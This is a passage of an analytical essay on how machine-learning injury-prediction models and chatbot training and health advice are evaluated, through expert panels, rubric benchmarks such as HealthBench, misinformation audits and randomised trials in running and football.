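*Machine learning approaches to injury risk prediction in sport* (Leckey, van Dyk and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 38 studies. The median study had 122 athletes and 57 injuries, although Aspetar's *There are many good reasons to screen your athletes* cites an estimate that detecting even small to moderate associations takes 200 injured athletes. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. A later review of 39 studies, *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Sports Injuries*, reports more favorable results, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.95 for the most common type of model. It also associates AI-informed prevention with 23 to 42 percent fewer injuries. Bahr would presumably ask whether giving the same prevention to every athlete, without the AI, would have worked as well.

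Most of these AUCs come from testing models on athletes similar to those used to build them, often from the same team. *Injury Prediction and Risk Modelling in Team Sports Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports that external validation (testing a finished model on a separate group) is rare. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* (Yao, 2026) cites an earlier review of 204 models in which no study had done external validation and few had reported calibration.

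Lima, Collings and colleagues (2026), in *Can Field-Based Screening Predict ACL Injury Risk in Women Footballers?*, built a model to predict ACL ruptures and tested it on new players. The original model used previous ACL rupture, jumping force and how far the knee falls inward on landing. It was built on data from 322 players, 15 of whom ruptured an ACL, and had an AUC of 0.78. In 320 new players, with 10 ruptures, the AUC fell to 0.67, and its confidence interval (0.49 to 0.82) included 0.5, the value expected by chance.

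The model was also poorly calibrated. It overestimated risk, and its calibration slope was 0.53, where 1 would be ideal, so it exaggerated the differences between players. If it gave one player four times the odds of another, the real figure was closer to two ($4^{0.53} \approx 2.1$). Previous rupture had an odds ratio of 8.4 in the original group and 0.87 in the new one. These ratios differ so much because they are based on few injured players, of whom 5 of 15 in the original group and 1 of 10 in the new one had a previous rupture. Lima and colleagues conclude that the tests may help to identify groups at higher risk but aren't ready for use with individuals.

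Van Dyk, who co-wrote the reply to Bahr, has since helped run a study close to the one called for there. In *Machine Learning Model Development and Evaluation for Non-contact Lower Limb Injury Risk*, Leckey, van Dyk and colleagues (2026) followed 129 professional rugby players in Ireland for three seasons, combining satellite tracking, daily wellness scores, repeated strength and flexibility tests, and injury history. They trained five types of model on 207 injuries and tested them on 54 later ones.

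The best model had an AUC of 0.66. It flagged 626 of 13,833 player-sessions, and 8 of those flags were correct, or one for every 77 false alarms. Injuries were still more common in flagged sessions, at 1.3 percent compared with 0.39 percent overall. The calculation is the same as for flagged weeks, but with a stronger warning sign and a much lower base rate. The most influential variable was whether the next session was a match, which a coach already knows. The study supports Bahr on prediction, but the researchers didn't assess calibration, so it can't show whether the model's risk estimates were accurate.

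### How a weak model gets a high score

Leakage can make a model seem better at predicting injury than it is. It occurs when a model learns from information it wouldn't have when making a real forecast. Yao found an extreme case in a public dataset of 1,000 youth basketball records of unknown origin. A model classified the injury risk of 200 held-back records perfectly, because whoever made the dataset had apparently derived the risk labels from strength and endurance, which were also inputs to the model. Without those two variables, the model was still 75 percent accurate but didn't identify a single high-risk player.

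Leakage can also happen when the same athlete appears in both the training and the test data, since the model may learn to recognise an injury-prone person instead of a warning sign. Fontana, Egbert and Toresdahl (2026), in *Predicting self‐reported injury status among runners*, avoided this by putting all of a runner's weeks in only one of the two sets. They studied 643 people training for the 2022 New York City Marathon and tried to predict, week by week, who would have an overuse injury that made them change or stop their training. The model used 27 variables, including training logs, pain, fatigue and the acute:chronic ratio.

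The model's AUC was 0.87 across all weeks. But injured runners tend to stay injured, so part of that score came from detecting injuries the runners already knew about. When Fontana and colleagues left out runners who were already modifying their training, the AUC fell to 0.67. The lower figure applies to a healthy runner who asks an app whether to do a planned long run.

Having few injuries per variable also inflates results. The median study in the 2024 review had 31 variables and fewer than two injuries for each. With so many variables, some will match the injuries by chance, and a flexible model will learn those coincidences along with any real pattern. The coincidences won't hold for new athletes. Fifteen of the 38 studies tried to make up for the shortage by oversampling, which means duplicating injury cases or generating artificial ones. This adds no new injuries to learn from, and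 if researchers do it before splitting the data into training and test sets, near-copies of the same injury end up in both.

Sometimes a model's reported score is misleading. *Predicting Injuries in Football Based on Data Collected from GPS-Based Wearable Sensors* (Piłka, Grzelak and colleagues, 2023) reports a precision of 92.4 percent (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 96.5 percent (the share of injuries the model caught). The test data had 371 events, 31 of them injuries. A model that caught 30 of the 31 with two or three false alarms would be right about 99 percent of the time, but the paper gives an accuracy of about 90 percent. The figures are consistent if precision and recall describe the uninjured events. In that case, the model caught only about two to four of the 31 injuries. Predicting "no injury" every time would have been right 91.6 percent of the time,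 slightly more often than the model.

### What counts as an injury

Researchers define injury in several ways. Some count time-loss injuries, others count medical-attention injuries (those that send an athlete to a clinician), and the broadest definition includes any complaint. The consensus definition for running combines the first two. It covers pain that makes someone restrict or stop running for three sessions or seven days, or consult a professional. Of the 38 studies in the 2024 review, 18 required time loss, with minimums ranging from one to nine days. Medical staff recorded the injuries in 30 studies, and five relied on athletes' own reports.

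The marathon data show how much the definition of injury matters. Each week the runners reported whether they were injured and how much the injury had changed their training. For each of four possible definitions, the table totals the answers that Fontana and colleagues published.

| What counts as an injury | Weeks with an injury (of 9,002) | New injuries after an injury-free week (of 6,801) |
|---|---|---|
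| Any reported injury | 1,642 (18.2%) | 413 (6.1%) |
| Any change to training | 1,151 (12.8%) | 293 (4.3%) |
| At least a moderate change | 543 (6.0%) | 123 (1.8%) |
| A major change, or stopping | 288 (3.2%) | 57 (0.8%) |

Every row covers the same runners and weeks, but the weekly risk of a new injury varies about sevenfold. The 2 percent in the flagged-weeks example is close to the figure in the third row. A company that wanted its app to look safe could choose the bottom row and truthfully report that fewer than 1 percent of healthy weeks led to an injury.

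There is no obvious point at which a problem becomes an injury. Lacey, Whyte and colleagues (2023), in *The Running Injury Continuum*, asked 31 recreational runners to describe how injuries develop. The runners came up with nine levels, from "running smooth" through "niggle" and "twinge" to a career-ending injury. By the consensus definition, 27 of them had been injured at some point, and all 31 had had a problem at one of the lower levels.

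Runners' behaviour also affects the injury count. If two runners have equally sore tendons and only one takes a week off, only that runner counts as injured under a time-loss definition. Someone who runs every day can miss three sessions in three days, while someone who runs only on Sundays would need three weeks. An AI coach that tells runners to ease off at the first niggle will cause more changes to training, and so more recorded injuries under the second definition in the table, even if it prevents serious ones. An evaluator could reduce this problem by recording pain separately from what the runner did about it.

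### Judging advice by one runner

Suppose a good 16-week plan carries a 2 percent risk of injury each week and a bad plan carries 4 percent. If the weeks are independent, the chances of at least one injury are

$$1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 28\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.96^{16} \approx 48\%$$

Suppose a grader thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad and watches one runner follow it. The probability that the plan was good rises from 50 to 58 percent if the runner finishes unhurt and falls to 37 percent if the runner gets injured. Neither result would justify a confident grade, and a typical case would be even less informative, because few plans are likely to double the risk every week. If the bad plan raises the weekly risk only to 2.5 percent, the probabilities are 52 percent without an injury and 45 percent with one.

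A single week is even weaker evidence. If the runner in the earlier example completes the 42 km week unharmed, a grader who thought risks of 2 and 4 percent were equally likely should raise their confidence in the 2 percent figure from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent. Users who blame Runna for their injuries may be right, but the injuries alone aren't enough to show it, just as another user's healthy season isn't enough to show that the app is safe.

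## First view: grade against the judgment of experts

One runner's season is weak evidence about a training plan, but a coach can judge the plan before anyone follows it. Wachholz et al. (2025) interviewed six coaches for an average of 48 minutes each and had them compare two 12-week half-marathon plans at the end. Comparing the plans by counting injuries would have taken at least 12 weeks and required far more than six runners.

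Expert grading can also catch dangerous advice before anyone is hurt by following it. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*) put 3,611 health questions to Google and checked its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results, against criteria that physicians had written. Where the criteria named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2 percent of the overviews made it.

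A coach can also weigh a whole plan, whereas each of the rules for the 42 km week uses a single number. The same week might be easy for someone who ran 60 km a week until last month and reckless for someone with a sore Achilles tendon, so a coach would ask which runner the plan is for.

Most professions already rely on this kind of judgment. Examiners pass or fail trainee doctors without waiting to see how their patients do over the next ten years. Evaluators who prefer to count injuries or check evidence also need experts, because someone has to decide what counts as an injury and what the evidence supports. The dispute about the acute:chronic ratio doesn't affect most coaching knowledge, and coaches on both sides would tell a beginner not to run a marathon next Sunday.

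### Setting up a panel

An evaluator first has to decide who counts as an expert. In *ChatGPT Generated Training Plans for Runners are not Rated Optimal*, Düking, Sperlich and colleagues (2024) required their experts to have a master's degree in sports science and five years of coaching. The choice can affect the verdict. In *The role of artificial intelligence in sports training*, 23 coaches and 36 athletes judged ChatGPT's swimming plans. Every coach would have used the plans after slight or significant changes, but a quarter of the athletes rejected them outright.

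Raters ideally shouldn't know who or what wrote a plan, since someone who distrusts chatbots may mark down a plan written by one. In *Physiological relevance and generation-level stability*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four chatbots each write five race-day plans for an imaginary 16-year-old sprint swimmer. They put all 20 plans into the same layout, removed the chatbots' names and shuffled the order. Then 32 swimming coaches marked every plan from 1 to 5 on 40 items. Each item came with a definition and a description of what deserved each mark, and ten other experts had tried out the form beforehand.

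ChatGPT had the highest average mark across the five plans requested from each chatbot, but its worst plan (4.03) scored slightly below Gemini's best (4.07). A study that graded only one plan from each could have wrongly ranked Gemini above ChatGPT.

Panels usually settle disagreements by discussion or by averaging. Averaging makes the result more repeatable, by an amount that a standard formula predicts. Let $r$ be the reliability of one rater's marks, meaning the share of their variation that comes from differences between plans rather than from the rater. The average of $k$ raters then has reliability

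$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The swimming coaches had an $r$ of 0.77, so the average of all 32 had a reliability of 0.99. In *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked 45 exercise plans that Gemini 2.5 had written in November 2025 for imaginary patients, such as someone with knee arthritis and a risk of falling. The average of the three had a reliability of only 0.139. That corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.05, so the researchers would have needed roughly 74 such experts to reach a reliability of 0.8.

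Part of the contrast comes from the plans. Zhao and colleagues compared four chatbots of visibly different quality, while all of Choi's plans came from one model, so the experts had fewer clear differences in quality to agree on. But Choi and colleagues also found that some experts put strict safety first, while others cared more about whether the patient could do the plan and whether it progressed. This difference remained despite a short session beforehand to align how the experts read the rubric.

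Each expert's marks on the ten items were correlated, which Choi and colleagues take as a sign that each expert applied a consistent standard. The correlation could also mean that each expert formed one overall impression and based all ten marks on it.

Many evaluators don't report inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent graders give the same mark to the same item. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Strategies for Large Language Model-Based Models in Exercise and Health Coaching*, reviewed 20 studies of AI coaches. Sixteen used human ratings, but only nine of the 20 gave any figure for agreement.

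### HealthBench and the model as grader

The best-known attempt to grade health advice at scale is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who practise across 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric.

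Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli and colleagues give two examples: an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The questions they used had a median of 12 criteria, and about 30 percent of the criteria described things to avoid. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and following instructions. If criterion $i$ is worth $p_i$ points, the score for one conversation is

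$$S = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{p_i>0} p_i}$$

A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off.

Grading against expert judgment works well when physicians agree on what deserves points. Suppose a supporter and a critic of the acute:chronic ratio each write a rubric for the 42 km week, and an app's answer includes a question about pain and a warning about the ratio but doesn't mention the long run.

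| Criterion | Supporter's points | Critic's points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about pain or recent injury | +8 | +8 | Yes |
| Suggests building up the long run gradually | +6 | +6 | No |
| Warns that a ratio of 1.4 is dangerous | +6 | −6 | Yes |
| **Score** | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | 2 ÷ 14 = 14% | |

The two rubrics differ in one sign, and the same answer goes from respectable to terrible.

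Changing a real rubric can likewise alter many individual verdicts while leaving the ranking of chatbots largely intact. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese practice, changing details such as drugs, emergency numbers and blood-pressure guidelines. It then graded 18 models with both the adapted rubrics and a plain translation. On the modified criteria, 17.7 percent of the verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3 percent when the same answers were simply graded again. Yet about nine in ten pairs of models kept their order. This is more reassuring for someone choosing a chatbot than for a runner deciding whether to follow one piece of advice.

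Physicians can't mark every answer to thousands of questions, so HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Agnoli and colleagues rechecked this grader on 3,000 examples that physicians had also marked. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for "met" and a score for "not met", then averages the two. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also compares its automated grader with the agreement between physicians, which was 0.772 on the same measure.

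A model grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without knowing more medicine than they do. Suppose each physician independently gives the usual verdict on a criterion 85 percent of the time. Two physicians then agree in $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5$ percent of cases, while a grader that always gives the usual verdict agrees with each of them in 85 percent. This grader has learned what physicians typically say, so if they are typically wrong about something, it will be wrong more consistently than they are.

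A model grader may also miss what the experts did not write down. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) adjusted a small language model to imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts described their criteria only after scoring, and a larger model might do better. Still, an experienced coach's unease about a particular week of training could be just as hard to put into a rubric.

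The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that by April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians on HealthBench, though OpenAI pointed out that doctors don't typically write chat-style answers. A harder successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), followed in April 2026. Physicians wrote its conversations about their own clinical work, and at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. The researchers cut 15,079 candidates to 525 cases, favouring those that were difficult for recent OpenAI models. In about a third of the cases, physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail.

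OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in a version for clinicians, scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI both built the test and ran its own models on it. The physicians scored low even though other physicians had written the rubrics. A rubric that several people compile and revise will probably contain more than any one doctor would think to write, so a high score may partly reward thoroughness. The AI Overviews, which averaged 283 words, earned 54.2 percent of the points for accuracy but only 21.6 percent of those for completeness.

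### What coaches made of AI running plans

HealthBench mostly grades single answers, while a runner may follow a plan for months. Düking and colleagues had ChatGPT write three six-week running plans on 23 May 2023 for an imaginary 20-year-old man. The first request gave no details. The second included that he ran 8 km twice a week, had a smartwatch and wanted to improve. The third added his heart rate, health, training history, testing equipment and a goal of improving by 3 to 5 percent, and the researchers also allowed several follow-up messages. Ten coaches rated each plan from 1 to 5 on 22 criteria.

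| Information in the request | Median overall mark | Criteria with a median below 3 | Criteria with a median of 3 | Criteria with a median above 3 | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Some | 3 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0.247 |
| Detailed | 4 | 1 | 8 | 13 | 0.00 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If $P_o$ is the share of pairs of marks that match and $P_e$ is the share that would match by luck, then

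$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The coaches agreed fairly well that the first plan was poor, but their marks for the best plan agreed no more than chance would predict. Kappa may overstate their disagreement, because it treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete mismatch and tends to be low when most marks are alike. But *A professional assessment of training plans for muscle hypertrophy and maximal strength* (2025) also reported a kappa of about zero for each of six strength-training plans, which were written by April 2024 models and marked by ten coaches on 27 criteria.

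The best running plan had a median below 3 on only one criterion, how it increased running volume, which is also the question sports scientists dispute. Düking and colleagues suggest that the coaches may have disagreed because "too rapid" progression has no agreed definition and because their coaching styles differ. At least half of the coaches marked the increase below 3, but the marks don't show what increase they would have accepted, or whether they would have accepted the same one.

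Because ChatGPT wrote all three plans, the study can't show whether a human coach would have done better. Wachholz et al. made that comparison by showing six elite-sport coaches a half-marathon plan by GPT-3.5 and one for beginners by Terrence Mahon, an experienced American running coach. All six thought the AI plan suited a first-time half-marathon runner better, mainly because it was shorter and easier to follow. One also objected that anyone fit enough for the volume in Mahon's plan wouldn't need to prepare for the race.

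Four of the six coaches correctly identified which plan came from an AI. Wachholz et al. conclude that even professional coaches often can't tell. But if all six had guessed at random, at least four would have been right about a third of the time, and only six correct answers would have passed the usual 5 percent significance test. The result therefore doesn't settle whether coaches can usually tell the plans apart. The coaches' preference for the AI plan is clearer, but the two plans differed in layout and wording as well as training, so that preference may have little to do with training load.

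Other panels have rated chatbots more highly on simple tasks than on hard ones. D'hoe, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Personal Trainers in Answering Common Exercise Training Questions*, asked nine personal trainers for the question their clients ask most often and their own answer to it. A panel of 18 trainers and nine topic experts preferred ChatGPT 3.5's answer overall on six of the nine questions and the trainer's answer on none. UltraRunning's *Should you use AI for your training plan* describes a study in which coaches found ChatGPT's programme for a beginner largely acceptable but rated its intermediate and advanced programmes "more incorrect than correct".

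Newer models have replaced all of these. The closest test of recent models is the swimming study, which used plans from March 2026. GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 4.23 out of 5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 3.9, and ByteDance's Doubao 3.22. Those are good marks from a careful panel, but the plans covered a single race day, so they didn't involve deciding how quickly to build up training.

The swimming study also shows how a rubric can build in an assumption, in this case that swimmers should cool down. Düking and colleagues criticise ChatGPT for recommending active recovery, because current evidence doesn't support a cool-down as an effective way to recover. Zhao and colleagues asked every chatbot for a cool-down and had the coaches mark it on 20 items, and ChatGPT's averaged 4.29. The studies don't strictly conflict, since some research on swimmers suggests that the right kind of cool-down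 helps clear lactate from the blood. But a chatbot that advised skipping the cool-down would have failed half of the swimming rubric, however well it justified the advice.

### The BMJ Open audit

In an audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026, Tiller et al. tested how chatbots handle subjects where misinformation is common. In February 2025 they gave five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 prompts each, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. An answer was problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

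Of the 250 answers, 30 percent were somewhat problematic and 19.6 percent were highly problematic, a total of 49.6 percent. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots refused to answer only twice.

The researchers wrote the prompts to push chatbots towards misinformation, so the audit doesn't show that half of ordinary health answers are bad. A gentler test of newer models, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, asked about a wrist injury and found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers (18 percent). All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash rather than ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and the researchers judged none of them potentially harmful. The gap between 18 and 50 percent could come from better models, easier questions or more lenient raters.

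Athletic performance had the second-worst results in the audit, after nutrition, while vaccines and cancer had the best. Jeukendrup, who co-wrote the audit, points out in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that commercial claims and pseudoscience saturate both sport and nutrition. This is a reasonable explanation, but different experts marked each subject, and the sports raters may have been stricter than the vaccine raters. Having some experts mark answers in two subjects would help to separate these explanations.

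The audit also checked the chatbots' references. The median completeness score was 40 percent, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. This check avoids the problem of disputed science because supporters and critics of the acute:chronic ratio can agree on whether an article exists. Newer models still fabricate references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that the share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2 to 50.0 percent for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0 to 58.3 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. But accurate references don't guarantee good advice. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported its statements and how accurate the overview was when graded with physicians' rubrics.

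### The standard where the science is open

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the right answer to each of the audit's closed prompts was the one that matched the scientific consensus. That standard is sensible for vaccines, but it doesn't work for the question of whether a high acute:chronic ratio causes injury, because there is no consensus to match.

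The raters also looked for false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. To spot it, a rater must have a view on which side the evidence favours. An answer that gives equal space to Gabbett and Impellizzeri might look like false balance to a critic of the ratio and like a fair summary to someone who thinks the question is open. Predefined criteria can't prevent this disagreement, because the raters would apply the same criterion with different beliefs about the evidence.

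The coaches who rated the running plans faced the same difficulty, without even a nominal consensus to consult. Each presumably relied on experience, which is valuable but comes from working with athletes whose injuries had many causes. A separate question is whether agreement among experts makes their answer more likely to be true.

An evaluator can limit the damage by marking disputed criteria separately. Coaches on both sides could mark the 42 km plan on its arithmetic, its attention to pain and whether a person with a job could fit it in. To assess the size of the increase, the evaluator could ask each coach what weekly distance and longest run they would set, and publish the spread of answers instead of an average mark. If seven of ten coaches would shorten the 15 km run, an app's developer could truthfully say that most of the panel found it too long, but couldn't cite the panel as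 proof that a shorter run prevents injuries.

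## Second view: grade by what happens to people who follow the advice

A coach who would shorten the 15 km run in the 42 km plan is predicting that a shorter run would injure fewer people. A randomised trial can test that prediction. An evaluator recruits runners, randomly assigns each one to the app's plan or a different plan, and counts the injuries in each group.

The evaluator doesn't need to know why runners get injured. Let $Y_1$ be 1 if a runner would get injured on the app's plan and 0 if not, and let $Y_0$ be the same for the other plan. Nobody can observe both for one runner. But chance gives the two groups, on average, the same ages, old injuries and training habits, along with any causes that researchers haven't thought of. So

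$$E[Y \mid \text{app}] - E[Y \mid \text{other plan}] = E[Y_1 - Y_0]$$

The left side is the difference between two injury rates, which anyone can calculate by counting injuries, and the right side is the average effect of the advice. Neither side contains acute load or chronic load, so supporters and critics of the ratio can accept the same result. In *The GRONORUN 2 study*, Bredeweg, Zijlstra and Buist (2010) planned a trial of four weeks of preparatory exercise for new runners and noted disagreement in the literature about what causes running injuries.

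Random assignment also solves the problem of the sore athlete who trains less. The evaluator assigns runners to groups by chance before the tendon starts to hurt, so soreness can't affect which group a runner is in. This protection holds only if the evaluator counts everyone in their original group, including people who ignored the plan. Runners in pain are more likely to quit, and leaving them out would make a harmful plan look safer than it is.

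A trial with a registered main outcome also leaves researchers less room to pick a convenient analysis. For his thesis, *Training load and health problems in football* (2021), Torstein Dalen-Lorentsen analysed the link between the acute:chronic ratio and health problems in 108 ways, and 24 of the analyses showed a significant association. Only about five would be expected by chance, but a researcher who ran just one of the analyses could have reported either a significant association or none.

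### The Norwegian football trial

*Does load management using the acute:chronic workload ratio prevent health problems?* (Dalen-Lorentsen, Bjørneboe and colleagues, 2020) tested the ratio in 34 elite youth football teams with 482 players. The trial randomised whole teams rather than individual players (cluster randomisation), because a coach could hardly plan half a squad's training by the ratio and ignore it for the other half. Eighteen teams used the ratio for the ten-month 2018 season, and 16 trained as usual.

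After each session, players in the ratio group reported how long and hard it had been. On Sunday evenings, their coach planned each player's next week. Software then calculated the coupled ratio the plan would produce and warned the coach if it was below 0.8 or above 1.5. Once a month, players in both groups reported any injury or illness from the previous seven days, however minor. A problem counted as substantial if it reduced training or performance at least moderately.

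| Players reporting | Ratio group | Control group | Difference (95% CI) | Relative risk (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any health problem | 65.7% | 63.8% | +1.8 points (−4.1 to 7.7) | 1.01 (0.91–1.12) |
| A substantial health problem | 31.1% | 35.3% | −4.1 points (−9.9 to 1.6) | 0.88 (0.72–1.06) |

The first row was the main outcome, and its interval mostly excludes a reduction of more than about a tenth. The second row is less conclusive, because the data fit anything from a quarter fewer substantial problems to slightly more.

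One explanation for a null result is that people didn't follow the programme. A companion survey, *Facilitators and barriers for implementation of a load management intervention in football*, puts compliance at 63 percent, but describes this in one place as the players' compliance and in another as the share of coaches who used the programme as intended. After the season, eight of the 11 remaining coaches in the ratio group answered a question about their use of the programme, and five said they had planned with the software every week. Five out of eight is 62.5 percent, so the compliance figure probably refers to these five coaches. Nobody recorded how often a warning changed a plan.

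Low adherence shrinks the measured effect. If a programme does nothing for people who don't use it, and a share $a$ of people use it, then

$$\text{effect of being offered it} = a \times \text{effect of using it}$$

The most favourable end of the interval for the main outcome is 4.1 fewer players with a problem per 100. Dividing by 0.63 gives 6.5, so even full use would probably not have brought the share below about 57 percent. This figure is rough because eight coaches' memories are a poor measure of $a$.

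Dropout and missing responses are a bigger worry, because they could undo the balance that randomization created between the groups. Nine teams withdrew soon after learning which group they were in. Seven of them were from the ratio group, and four of those seven said they would rather be controls. Of the 482 players, 88 never answered a health questionnaire. The response rate was 62 percent in the ratio group and 76 percent in the control group.

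The trial is good evidence that giving coaches the ratio and a target range does not make a large difference to how many elite teenage players are hurt or ill. It is weaker evidence about the theory behind the ratio, because the control teams recorded no training loads and nobody knows whether the two groups trained differently. If the control coaches already avoided sudden jumps in load, both groups trained in much the same way.

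The trial is also less informative about injuries than its fame might suggest, because it counted a cold as a health problem. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Training load management to reduce injuries in elite youth football* (2018), lists injuries that sidelined players as a secondary outcome. The published article replaces that outcome with substantial health problems.

The researchers also defend load management. In *Does load management using the Acute:Chronic Workload Ratio prevent health problems?*, a summary for practitioners on klokavskade.no, they call their programme "one-size-fits-all". Staff at elite clubs, by contrast, weigh load alongside injury history, wellness, conversations with the player and the importance of the next match. The researchers advise practitioners not to abandon load management, whose main purpose has always been better performance.

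This is a fair defence of a club physiotherapist, but not of a watch that shows every owner the same range. The watch is much closer to what the trial tested. The reply also gives no evidence that the clubs' more personal approach prevents injuries, and testing that would need a separate trial.

A panel of experts would probably have approved the Norwegian programme. In the companion survey, all the coaches and 90 percent of the players strongly believed that load management could help reduce injury risk.

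### Trials of running plans

Researchers tested the 10 percent rule in runners well before the football trial. *No effect of a graded training program* (2008), by the Dutch researcher Ida Buist and colleagues, reports on 532 beginners preparing for a four-mile run. The researchers randomly assigned them to a standard eight-week programme or a 13-week programme that followed the rule. They defined an injury as any leg or back complaint that restricted running for at least a week. In the 13-week group, 20.8 percent of runners got injured, compared with 20.3 percent in the eight-week group.

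An app developer who says that the 10 percent rule prevents injuries in beginners has to explain this result. But the result doesn't show that the speed of progression is irrelevant. The standard programme was presumably sensible too, so the trial provides little evidence about reckless increases in training. The slower programme also gave people five more weeks in which to get hurt. If both groups reported injuries only during their own programme, and at a steady rate, the weekly risk was about 1.8 percent on the slower programme and 2.8 percent on the standard one. Even then, beginners on the slower programme were no more likely to reach the start line uninjured, because the extra weeks offset the lower weekly risk.

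*A Randomized Pilot Study Comparing the Impact of Strengthening-Based Running Training*, a newer trial, tested replacing some running with strength work in 74 university students who were new to running. The difference in injuries was not significant ($p = 0.08$), and 53 percent of the strength group and 42 percent of the running group dropped out, so the trial provides very little evidence about injury. No published trial seems to have tested a cap on session spikes, the rule that the Garmin-RUNSAFE data support.

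### Trials of AI coaching

Trials of AI training advice are rare. *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?* (Liu, Huang and Shen, 2026) found 64 studies of generative AI in sport and exercise, only two of which were randomised trials. Most of the others examined what the AI wrote or what people thought of it.

Diabetes prevention offers a better test, since it also involves months of advice about exercise. Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes who were overweight or obese to an AI-led programme or one with remote human coaches. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* describes the AI programme as a phone app that sent personal recommendations and notifications, with no human coaching. Success meant meeting one of several combined targets for weight, blood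 sugar and physical activity. After 12 months, 31.7 percent of the AI group and 31.9 percent of the human-coached group had succeeded, according to the review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*.

This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a margin the researchers choose in advance. The AI programme passed, and the data make a shortfall of more than 8.2 percentage points unlikely. Another review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, reports that more people started and finished the AI programme, though their clinical results were no better. Even so, a programme that does as well as human coaches without using any could reach far more people.

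A trial of a nutrition chatbot was less encouraging. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a chatbot that gave feedback on food diaries. The first sent scripted messages, the second used a small language model to reword them, and the third added counselling from a model about problems such as stress eating. In a separate test, crowd workers had preferred about 65 percent of the reworded messages. But after seven weeks, the 81 participants who finished showed no consistent benefit from the language model in diet, mood or engagement. One of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce.

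The model was Llama 3 8B, which is very small by current standards, and a newer chatbot might well do better. But the crowd workers' preference did not predict what happened when people used the chatbot every week.

### When the model is right and its user isn't

The gap between a model's answer and its user's decision was even larger in a study of medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

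The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the full description, but in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations with participants, depending on the model. Participants included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of their final answers, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, no better than the control group.

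Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. Across all the conversations, the models proposed 2.2 conditions on average, and only about a third of these were correct, so participants had to choose among them without medical knowledge. A runner who asks about the 42 km week without mentioning a sore Achilles tendon could get a similarly unhelpful answer, even from a model that can answer questions about tendons accurately.

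All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The more lasting finding is that tests without real participants didn't reveal the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them, and simulated participants did better than real ones.

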